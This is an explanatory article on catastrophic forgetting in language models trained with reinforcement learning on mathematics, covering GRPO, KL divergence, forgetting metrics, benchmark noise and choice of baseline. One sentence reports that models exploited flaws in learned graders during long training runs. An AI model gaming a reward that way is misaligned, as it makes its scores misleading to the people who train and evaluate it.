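# Catastrophic forgetting in language models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and how it is measured

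## What does it mean for a language model to forget?

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on something else makes it lose an ability it already had. Researchers first described it in small networks in the late 1980s, and it also happens in large language models. Developers usually take a model that can already do many things and train it further on a single kind of task. In recent years, they have often used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics. This raises the model's mathematics scores, but the effect on its other abilities is harder to predict. Scores on science questions, coding or following instructions may fall, though in some experiments they rise.

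### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Strictly speaking, a base model has had only pretraining, though many papers use the term for whatever model they started with. "Starting checkpoint" is the safer term for the model just before the training under study, regardless of any earlier training.

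A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) next. They collect prompts with good answers written by people or a stronger model, and train the network to give each token of those answers a higher probability. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes SFT as groundwork for the reinforcement learning that follows, because without it a model may get little reliable signal from reinforcement learning or may reason in text that nobody can read.

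In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and something else scores them. For several years the scorer was usually a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. The report named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

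Mathematics suits RLVR because answers to problems with a definite result are easy to check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model put the final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. Other domains qualify in principle, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. But code needs a suite of tests and a safe place to run it, and essays have no such checker. A learned grader could score an essay, but DeepSeek didn't use learned graders in its reasoning training because it had seen models exploit the graders' flaws in long training runs.

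DeepSeek trained a base model with reinforcement learning on checkable problems in mathematics, coding and logic, without first using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students.

### GRPO, step by step

The common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of an older method called PPO. PPO needs an extra network to estimate how well the model ought to do on each question. GRPO takes that estimate from the model's other answers to the same question. One round goes like this:

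1. The current model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question, DeepSeek-R1-Zero 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeekMath itself still used a learned reward model here.)
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which expresses how much better or worse the answer did than its group.
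4. An update raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

The formula for the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where rᵢ is that answer's reward. Take eight answers to a problem, two of them correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Had only one answer been correct, it would have received +2.65, so the rarer the success, the harder the push towards it. The push is also indiscriminate. All the tokens of a correct answer share the same +1.73, including those in a muddled middle step that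 happened to do no harm.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. The question then contributes nothing to the update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, except through GRPO's optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

GRPO has a second way to limit how much the model changes, called clipping. Training code tends to generate many answers at once and then make several updates from them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run produced 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches with one update each, so by the last batch the model had been updated 15 times since it generated the answers. GRPO therefore compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the update favors, moving it further no longer improves the training objective.

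Several variants of GRPO change these details. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation (so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25), and DAPO, which loosens the clipping. Two experiments described as using GRPO may therefore have used slightly different algorithms.

Training is on-policy when the current model generates the answers, and off-policy when they come from another source or an older version of the model. SFT on somebody else's solutions is off-policy, and GRPO is on-policy or close to it. DeepSeekMath writes both methods as one formula, in which each token's log-probability moves by some weight. The weight is always 1 in SFT, but in GRPO it depends on the reward and can be negative. The methods therefore differ in both where the answers come from and how they are weighted, and either difference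 might help explain why reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than SFT.

### KL divergence

The drift penalty relies on a quantity that turns up all over the literature on forgetting. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs,

D(P‖Q) = sum over all outputs x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

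The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under P to its probability under Q, with each output weighted by its probability under P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Because of this weighting, the measure's value depends on which model's outputs are averaged over. Suppose a starting checkpoint opens its reply to a prompt with a worked derivation half the time and a bare answer the other half, and that after training the split is 90 to 10. Averaging over the trained model's outputs gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. Averaging over the starting checkpoint's outputs gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. At a split of 99 to 1, the two values are 0.64 and 1.61. As the bare answer's share approaches zero, the first value levels off at 0.69 while the second grows without limit. Averaging over the starting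 checkpoint's outputs is therefore much more sensitive to the complete loss of an old behaviour, which matters when measuring forgetting.

GRPO's penalty uses the milder direction, the average over the trained model's own outputs. The training code estimates this average from the tokens the model wrote, because listing every possible answer is infeasible. DeepSeekMath multiplied the penalty by 0.04, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero multiplied it by only 0.001. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent drift but did little to keep the model close to its starting checkpoint.

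Papers often call the two directions forward and reverse. As *TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms, SFT minimises the forward divergence, which averages over the outputs of the expert that the model imitates, and reinforcement learning works on the reverse divergence, which averages over the model's own outputs. A KL figure also depends on the prompts used to measure it. A model can change a lot on algebra problems and hardly at all on requests for a poem, so the same pair of models can have very different KL figures on the two sets of prompts.

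### Forgetting, defined

Fu and colleagues define forgetting as a model's performance on prior tasks after training minus its performance on them before. A model that correctly answered 50% of a set of science questions before its mathematics training and 44% afterwards scores −6 percentage points. If the figure is positive, the new training has improved performance on the old task, which is called backward transfer. Retention is the general word for how much of the earlier performance remains.

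Rofin and colleagues say a model has suffered catastrophic forgetting when its loss on tasks outside the new training data is far higher than before. Loss is the model's error in predicting the tokens of a given text. This definition can disagree with the one based on accuracy, because a model can give the right option less probability than it used to and still pick it. Its loss then gets worse while its accuracy stays the same. Neither definition specifies what caused the decline. A score can drop, for example, because the model has stopped writing its answers in the format that the scoring program expects.

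Papers differ on what counts as "outside the new training data". Rofin and colleagues call a benchmark out-of-distribution when it tests something unrelated to the training under study. Others use the term for tasks that resemble the training data but differ in some property. DeepSeekMath trained on questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and counted all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain, though these were mathematics tests as well. A model's gain on them is weak evidence about its ability in chemistry. The stricter sense, a kind of task that was absent from the training, is the useful one for studying forgetting.

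The idea of catastrophic forgetting is much older than language models. Fu and colleagues credit it to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who in 1989 taught a small network one set of addition facts and then a second, and found that it forgot the first. Robert French's 1999 review covered the decade of work that followed on the problem in similar networks.

Most of the first studies of forgetting in fine-tuned language models predate RLVR, so they provide little evidence about it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of them. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 found that training on human preferences weakened other abilities, an effect it called an "alignment tax", and reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original pretraining. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models of between one and seven billion parameters on a series of instruction tasks.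 Domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined, and the larger models declined more. Experiments with the TRACE benchmark showed that training on a sequence of new tasks could weaken instruction-following and safety behaviour as well as general ability.

DeepSeekMath describes an early case of forgetting during mathematics training, though in pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on code and then on mathematics. During the mathematics stage, its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 25.0% to 12.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, rose from 25.0% to 36.2%. When DeepSeek mixed the same amounts of code and mathematics into a single run, the HumanEval score was 29.3%, so the order of training caused the drop in coding ability, not the mathematics itself.

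These losses are a problem for anyone who deploys the model because the training reward, which measures only mathematics, rises without giving any warning of them. Suppose a company adopts the new version for its better reasoning and uses it to extract invoice data into a fixed format. If the model has become worse at following formatting instructions, the company may first find out when its software breaks. A decline in safety behaviour would be even harder to notice. Developers who tested the previous version cannot assume that their results apply to the new one.

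Repairing forgetting also costs money because it requires more training. DeepSeek found R1-Zero weak at writing and open-domain questions, and its successor, DeepSeek-R1, went through further rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning that included general material. R1-Zero may not have forgotten these skills, since its base model had never been trained as an assistant. The amount of training that could cause forgetting has also grown. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, showed an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, made up 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

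### The tests that recur

GPQA is the benchmark that appears most often in arguments about forgetting. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023. They paid people with PhD-level training in biology, physics and chemistry to write multiple-choice questions that a web search would not answer. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) gives its size as 448 questions. Most papers use GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

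According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs score 65%, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with access to the web. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a widely available implementation of the test, gives 69.7% for experts. The best models score higher than both groups, and GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3% in Artificial Analysis's runs. But experiments on forgetting mostly use far smaller models. Because guessing alone would score about 25%, a model that starts at 30% can lose only about five points by forgetting what it knew. Scores well below 25%, which Epoch AI saw with three older open models, are probably due to the answer format.

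MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is broader and easier. It was built from the older MMLU by removing questions that most of a panel of small models could answer, adding harder ones and raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. It has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, with 9.47 options on average, so guessing yields a little over 10%. When the scoring program cannot find an answer in the model's output, it picks an option at random, whereas Epoch AI's GPQA scoring gives no credit. Because one of the 14 subjects is mathematics, a rise in the overall score after mathematics training partly reflects improvement in mathematics itself, so the scores for separate subjects are more informative.

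Many studies measure coding ability with *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), which collects problems from the competition sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each contest. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's hidden tests, about 17 on average. Testers can use the dates to select only problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. Jain and colleagues found that one DeepSeek model did markedly worse on LeetCode problems from after August 2023, probably because its training data included the earlier ones. The collection keeps growing, so two LiveCodeBench scores are comparable only if they cover problems from the same months.

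IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas or replying only in JSON, a data format. They report four scores. Two measure the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction, and two measure the share of single instructions it followed. Each pair has a strict version and a loose version, which ignores things like stray asterisks or an opening pleasantry. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on whole prompts with strict scoring and 85.4% on single instructions with loose scoring, a difference of more than eight points on the same answers. Readers therefore need to know which score a paper used to interpret a reported drop on IFEval.

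Most of these scores are pass@1, the share of questions that a model gets right in one try. Pass@N is the share that it gets right in at least one of N tries. The difference can be enormous: the model in Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate pass@N without too much noise, they generated n answers per problem, more than they needed, counted the c correct ones and computed the chance that a random draw of N contains at least one of them:

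pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers out of n. For the earlier eight answers, two of them correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Estimating pass@4 as 1 − 0.75⁴ instead gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased in general.

Training can change pass@1 without changing pass@N. DeepSeekMath found that reinforcement learning made its model's majority answer right more often on GSM8K and MATH but did not raise pass@N, and concluded that the training had mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. By the same reasoning, if pass@1 on an unrelated task falls after mathematics training but pass@N does not, the model can still produce the right answers but does so less often.

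## How is forgetting measured on tasks outside the training domain?

Researchers usually measure forgetting by the change in a model's average score on a benchmark, which shows only the net effect of gains and losses. For example, a model could answer 100 of 200 science questions correctly both before and after mathematics training, even if it lost 30 of its original correct answers and gained 30 new ones.

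*Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports a real case, though on a mathematics test. After fine-tuning, the small open model Qwen-2-7B fell 6.5 points on MATH, from 46.2% to 39.7%. About 9.1% of the questions went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right.

### Counting lost and gained questions

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that averages suit tasks with interchangeable examples, such as recognising cats in photographs. Facts are not interchangeable, since knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the two models question by question and count the changes in each direction:

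F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

N is the number of questions, F is forgetting, and BT is backward transfer. In the example above, F and BT are both 30/200, or 15%. BT minus F always equals the change in the average score, which is the usual measure. Reporting both also shows what share of answers went from right to wrong and what share went from wrong to right.

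On multiple-choice tests, some of that turnover is luck. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will show an F of 25% (0.5 × 0.5) without knowing anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the k options. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy a has guessed a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions correctly. Losing a question by luck takes a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it:

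F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The formula for gains by luck comes to the same product. The corrected measures subtract it and stop at zero:

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

BT_true = max(BT − F_chance, 0)

With four options and an accuracy of 50% before and after, lucky guesses make up 0.5/3 = 16.7% of the questions, which leaves 33.3% that the model knew. F_chance is 16.7% × 50% = 8.3%, so F_true is 15% − 8.3% = 6.7%, or about 13 of the 30 lost questions. Harmon and colleagues also report a ceiling, the share of questions the model knew to begin with. Here it is 33.3%, so the model has forgotten a fifth of what it knew. (Their own example, a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, contains a slip: they give the corrected figure as about 6%, but the formula gives 8% if the model gained no questions.)

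The correction can be too small. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses, 16.7% in the example, by the error rate on all questions, 50%. But a model that guessed on a question before training will probably guess again, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. A model that learned and forgot nothing, but made every guess afresh, would lose 16.7% × 75% = 12.5% of the questions, or 25 of the 200, and gain as many. The correction would subtract only 8.3%, leaving 4.2% as apparent forgetting. If the model instead repeated its old guesses, it would lose no questions by chance, and the correction would be too large.

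Harmon and colleagues also checked the measure by running every test with at least three random seeds and counting a question as lost only if two runs agreed on it both before and after training. The results correlated closely with the corrected measure. However, F_true shows only that a model has stopped giving right answers, and they point out that the model may still have the knowledge.

### Losses and gains by type of training

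Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, using 18 public benchmarks divided into close to 100 sub-benchmarks. They call forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of the questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high when it affects more than 20%. The table gives the corrected overall figures for some of the models.

| Training | Model | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
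| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
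| Reasoning training, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training, small dataset | LIMO v1 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training, large dataset | OpenThinker 7B | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Reasoning training, large dataset | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning training, large dataset | INTELLECT-2 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning training, large dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
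| Reasoning training, large dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The Llama 3.1 row shows the same pattern as the 200-question example, but in a real model. Instruction tuning changed the model's average by less than one point, even though its answers to about a tenth of the questions went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right.

Further pretraining on a single domain brought few gains in other domains, and mathematics caused more forgetting than code. Qwen2.5-Math lost 20.0% of the liberal arts questions. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with large gains in mathematics. Reasoning training from a base model usually caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning and brought larger gains, mostly in mathematics and logic, though Harmon and colleagues attributed much of the gain to better instruction-following. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct,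 whose training included GRPO. It lost questions in every category, mainly because it did not follow the prompt's instructions and sometimes wrote random multilingual text.

Training on small reasoning datasets had little effect on performance outside mathematics. The effect of large datasets ranged from almost no change to the worst losses in the study, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained this variation. The breadth of the training data seemed to matter most. Models trained on only mathematics or code tended to forget more than models trained on a mixture, especially in general knowledge and the liberal arts. Larger models tended to forget less. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models, forgetting fell from 13.0% at three billion parameters to 8.4% at 32 billion.

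Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that the method makes no difference, because they compared existing public models that also differed in size, data and starting checkpoint. INTELLECT-2, for instance, is a reinforcement learning model with very little forgetting (1.3%), but it also gained almost nothing on the mathematics it was trained for, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training barely changed it. The 1.3% is perhaps better read as the measure's background noise for a large, accurate model.

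The overall figures also average over categories that moved in opposite directions. R1-Distill-Llama lost 9.3% overall and 29.0% in the category called Culture, but gained 35.0% in multiple-choice mathematics. The Culture category is narrower than its name suggests, since it consists of two tasks from one benchmark, on understanding sports and recommending films.

### How much of a change is noise

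A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked, so its scores carry a sampling error. For a score p on N questions, with one answer to each, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

A score of 40% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/198) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 47%. If two such scores are compared as if they came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is 4.9 points. A model's score would then have to drop by nearly ten points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and many reported losses on GPQA-Diamond are smaller than that.

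Both models answer the same questions, though, and a hard question is usually hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired analysis, which takes the difference on each question before averaging. With one answer per question, its standard error depends only on the questions that changed:

SE = √((F + BT − (BT − F)²)/N)

Suppose that after training, a model gets 12 of the 198 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 8 right that it used to get wrong. Its score falls by 2.0 points. Pairing the answers by question reduces the standard error from 4.9 points to 2.3, but the drop is still smaller than one standard error. If training had no real effect, each of the 20 changed answers would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and at least 12 would be losses about a quarter of the time.

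Scores also vary because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model scores, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise.

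How much it helps to sample several answers per question depends on how much the model's chance of answering correctly varies between questions. Suppose a test has 198 questions, and a model has a 70% chance on half of them and a 10% chance on the other half, for an average of 40%. The standard error of its score is 3.5 points with one answer per question, 2.7 with three and 2.1 with 1,024. More answers would barely lower it further, because the remaining error comes from having only 198 questions.

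Sampling several answers per question reduces noise much more when two scores are compared on the same questions. If training didn't change the model's chance of answering each question correctly, the only noise would come from the sampled answers. The difference between the scores before and after training would then have a standard error of 3.9 points with one answer per question, 2.2 with three and 0.1 with 1,024. Miller also recommends resampling answers, but advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, so changing it changes the behaviour being tested.

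Repeated answers can also make a result look more certain than it is. Treating three answers to each of 198 questions as 594 separate questions would give the model above a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 2.7. With 1,024 answers per question, the same mistake gives 0.1 instead of 2.1. Treating all the answers to one question as a cluster corrects this, and *evalci* cites work in which doing so made standard errors more than three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. The paper's own method includes a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. A study of forgetting could run this test on the starting checkpoint to see how large a "loss" appears without any training.

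### One pair of models, two results

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on GPQA-Diamond before and after GRPO training on mathematics problems. They tested each version twice, with different settings, once to look for forgetting and once to estimate pass@N.

| | Forgetting test | Pass@N test |
|---|---|---|
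| Answers per question | 3 | 1,024 |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Longest answer allowed (tokens) | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Score before training | 38.1% | 39.0% |
| Score after training | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| Change (points) | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Both tests also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Cheng and colleagues report that the forgetting test also limited sampling to the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but they list no such limit for the pass@N test.

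Mathematics training appears to have reduced the model's science ability by about two points in the first result and hardly at all in the second. The number of answers per question could explain this difference by itself. The imaginary model with 70% and 10% chances of answering correctly is a fair stand-in for Gemma, because its pass@4 is 67%, close to the 64% that Cheng and colleagues measured for Gemma before training. With three answers per question, its score would vary by about 2.2 points between two runs with no training in between, as much as the reported loss.

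The result from 1,024 answers is much more precise, and the drop of 0.4 points is probably real for these 198 questions at these settings. It is weaker evidence about graduate-level science in general. If training typically moved the model's chance of answering a question correctly by 15 points, up on some questions and down on others, the choice of questions alone would give the average change a standard error of 1.1 points.

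The settings probably matter too. Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model in the same study, scored 42.4% in the forgetting test and 36.7% in the pass@N test. Noise in the answers is unlikely to explain this 5.7-point difference, because with three answers per question its standard error is at most 2.0 points. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent, and a lower length limit cuts off long answers before they reach a conclusion, but both settings changed at once, so their effects cannot be separated. Mathematics training appeared to raise this model's GPQA-Diamond score by 4.9 points under one set of settings and by about nine under the other. Scores from before and after training are therefore comparable only if the settings match, and even then the size of the change may hold only for those settings. The choice of starting checkpoint, prompt and answer format can also change a result.

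Random guessing can inflate pass@N on multiple-choice tests. A program that chooses among four options at random has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries. Qwen3-14B-Base reached 100% on GPQA-Diamond with 1,024 tries per question, but that isn't evidence that it could work out all the answers. A high pass@N after training is good evidence of retained ability only on tasks where guessing is very unlikely to work, such as programming problems.

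### Choosing the tests

There is no standard set of tests for forgetting, so each group of researchers assembles its own. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) used MMLU for knowledge, several tests of common-sense and other reasoning, a reading test drawn from school exams, and a test of social bias. One of the reasoning tests covered mathematics. This was not a problem in their study, which examined instruction tuning on other tasks, but after mathematics training, gains on such a test could hide losses elsewhere.

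Researchers who train models on mathematics often remove mathematics questions from general benchmarks to measure forgetting on other tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with three benchmarks in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*. They removed MMLU's mathematics-related subjects, such as abstract algebra, high-school statistics, and elementary, high-school and college mathematics. They also removed the mathematics category from MMLU-Pro. AGIEval is a collection of questions from standardised exams, and they removed its mathematics sections from the American SAT and the Chinese Gaokao, along with two other sets of mathematics problems.

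Removing the mathematics questions from a test still leaves some mathematics, because physics and chemistry questions can involve a lot of calculation. A model that gets better at algebra may gain points by making fewer slips in physics problems, which can mask a loss of physics knowledge. Which questions count as mathematics is also a matter of judgement. Harmon and colleagues keep the mathematics questions but report them as a separate group, which includes MMLU's econometrics and formal logic. Neither subject is among the examples that Wang and colleagues give of what they removed.

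Choosing benchmarks by their results can bias a measurement of forgetting. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares how much a model forgets when it is fine-tuned on mathematics with each of two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The study left out WinoGrande and BoolQ, which test common sense and reading, on the grounds that scores on them had improved and so did not reflect forgetting. This is defensible for ranking two optimisers on the same tests. But an average over the remaining tests cannot show how much mathematics training harms a model overall, because it omits benchmarks on which the model improved. A model can also forget how to answer many questions on a benchmark while its score rises, if it learns to answer even more.

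Averaging benchmark scores hides differences between them, even when the benchmarks are fairly chosen. Wang and colleagues combine their three reduced benchmarks into one general score. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, SFT on mathematics lowered this score by about eight points, from 45.2% to 37.3%. In their repeated runs, the model lost 13.0 points on MMLU, 6.8 on AGIEval and only 3.9 on MMLU-Pro. They also report the overall loss as 17.6% of the original score, so it helps to check whether a paper gives percentage points or a relative drop. Neither measure accounts for guessing. On four-option MMLU, where guessing alone would score 25%, the model fell from 61.2% to 48.2%. That is a relative drop of 21%, but the model lost 36% of its advantage over chance.

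Averaging scores across very different tasks can show a gain even when most scores fall. Cheng and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained Gemma model on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and its score fell on ten of them. The median change was a loss of 1.2 points, but the mean change was a gain of 0.9, largely because the score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, rose by 26.3. The mean also combines different units. CoQA measures the overlap between the model's words and a reference answer, while other benchmarks count correct choices or measure the share of a program's tests that pass.

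## Which model is the right baseline?

Whether a model appears to have lost ability depends on which earlier model researchers compare it with. Studies of mathematics training start from a base model, an instruction-tuned model, or a distilled reasoning model, which has already learned to imitate a stronger model's long worked solutions.

Qwen3-4B can illustrate all three baselines. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a GPQA score of 36.9% for the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The finished Qwen3-4B, trained partly by distillation from larger models, can either write out long reasoning before it answers (thinking mode) or reply more like an ordinary instruction-tuned model. It scored 55.9% on GPQA-Diamond with thinking on and 41.7% with thinking off. Suppose a version trained on mathematics then scored 45%. Its score would be about eight points above the base model's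 and three above the finished model's with thinking off, but eleven below the finished model's with thinking on.

### What a drop from each baseline would show

A drop in score from a base model would be the most direct evidence that training had damaged something learned in pretraining, because a base model has had no other training to forget. It is also the easiest drop to miss, because base models often fail to answer in the form a test requires. Mathematics training tends to correct this, which raises the score and can hide a loss. Base models also differ. According to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions because their pretraining included a lot of synthetic data.

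An instruction-tuned model usually answers in the requested format from the start, so gains from better formatting are less likely to hide a loss. But the loss is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost knowledge from pretraining or only habits from instruction tuning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids instruction-tuned models in its main experiments for a similar reason.

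If the baseline is a distilled reasoning model, a drop in score could mean that reinforcement learning undid part of the distillation, for example by shortening the model's reasoning. However, in one Qwen3 experiment, reinforcement learning on only mathematics and code raised a distilled 8B model's GPQA-Diamond score from 55.6% to 61.3%.

The right baseline depends on the question. A company that wants to replace a deployed model should compare the new version with the deployed one. A researcher who wants to know whether reinforcement learning erases pretrained knowledge needs the base model's score, measured in a way that does not underestimate that knowledge.

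### One recipe, two verdicts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found both a gain and a loss on GPQA after mathematics training with the same recipe. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from each of four domains: mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The model wrote eight answers per problem, each up to 16,384 tokens long, and the training had no KL penalty. The paper's text gives 15 passes through the data, but the configuration in its appendix gives six. They trained the base model on one domain in some runs, and on science followed by a second domain in others.

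| Training | GPQA before (%) | GPQA after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, from the base model | 10.7 | 19.6 |
| Science, from the base model | 9.6 | 36.9 |
| Logic, from the base model | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Puzzles, from the base model | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics, after science | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Logic, after science | 38.3 | 37.5 |
| Puzzles, after science | 38.3 | 37.5 |

Mathematics training raised the science score by 9.0 points when it started from the base model, but lowered it by 12.9 points when it followed science training. Yang and colleagues interpret the gain as transfer from mathematics to science and the loss as interference.

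The gain is weak evidence of transfer, because both 10.7% and 19.6% are below the 25% that random guessing would give. Scores that low probably mean many answers were unreadable. Suppose the model's readable answers were right 36.9% of the time, the score *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives it. It would then score 10.7% if 29% of its answers were readable, and 19.6% if 53% were. Learning to finish an answer and name an option could explain the whole gain, without any improvement in science.

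The other runs support the same conclusion. Puzzle training raised GPQA by 18.5 points, twice as much as mathematics training did, although puzzles seem unlikely to teach chemistry. Logic training, on puzzles about which characters are lying, raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 24.2 points, compared with 25.7 for mathematics training. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already taught the model a lot of mathematics, which training in any domain could activate, but better-formed answers would produce much the same pattern of gains.

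The loss after science training is too large to be sampling noise, but its cause is also uncertain. The final score of 25.4% is about what guessing would give, so the model may have lost nearly all its ability on these questions. But a model that kept its full ability and stopped giving readable answers to a third of the questions would get almost the same score, since two-thirds of 38.3% is 25.5%. The science data was all multiple-choice questions, so mathematics training could have made the model less likely to end with a letter. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because logic training doesn't include multiple-choice questions either, and it lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

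The choice of baseline also determines whether the model that had both stages of training appears to have improved or declined. Its score of 25.4% is 12.9 points below the science-trained model's. It is also 11.5 points below the base model's 36.9% in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, but nearly 15 points above the base model's 10.7% in the training log. The science-trained model's final score of 38.3% is a gain of 27 points in the log, but only 1.4 points above the report's base score.

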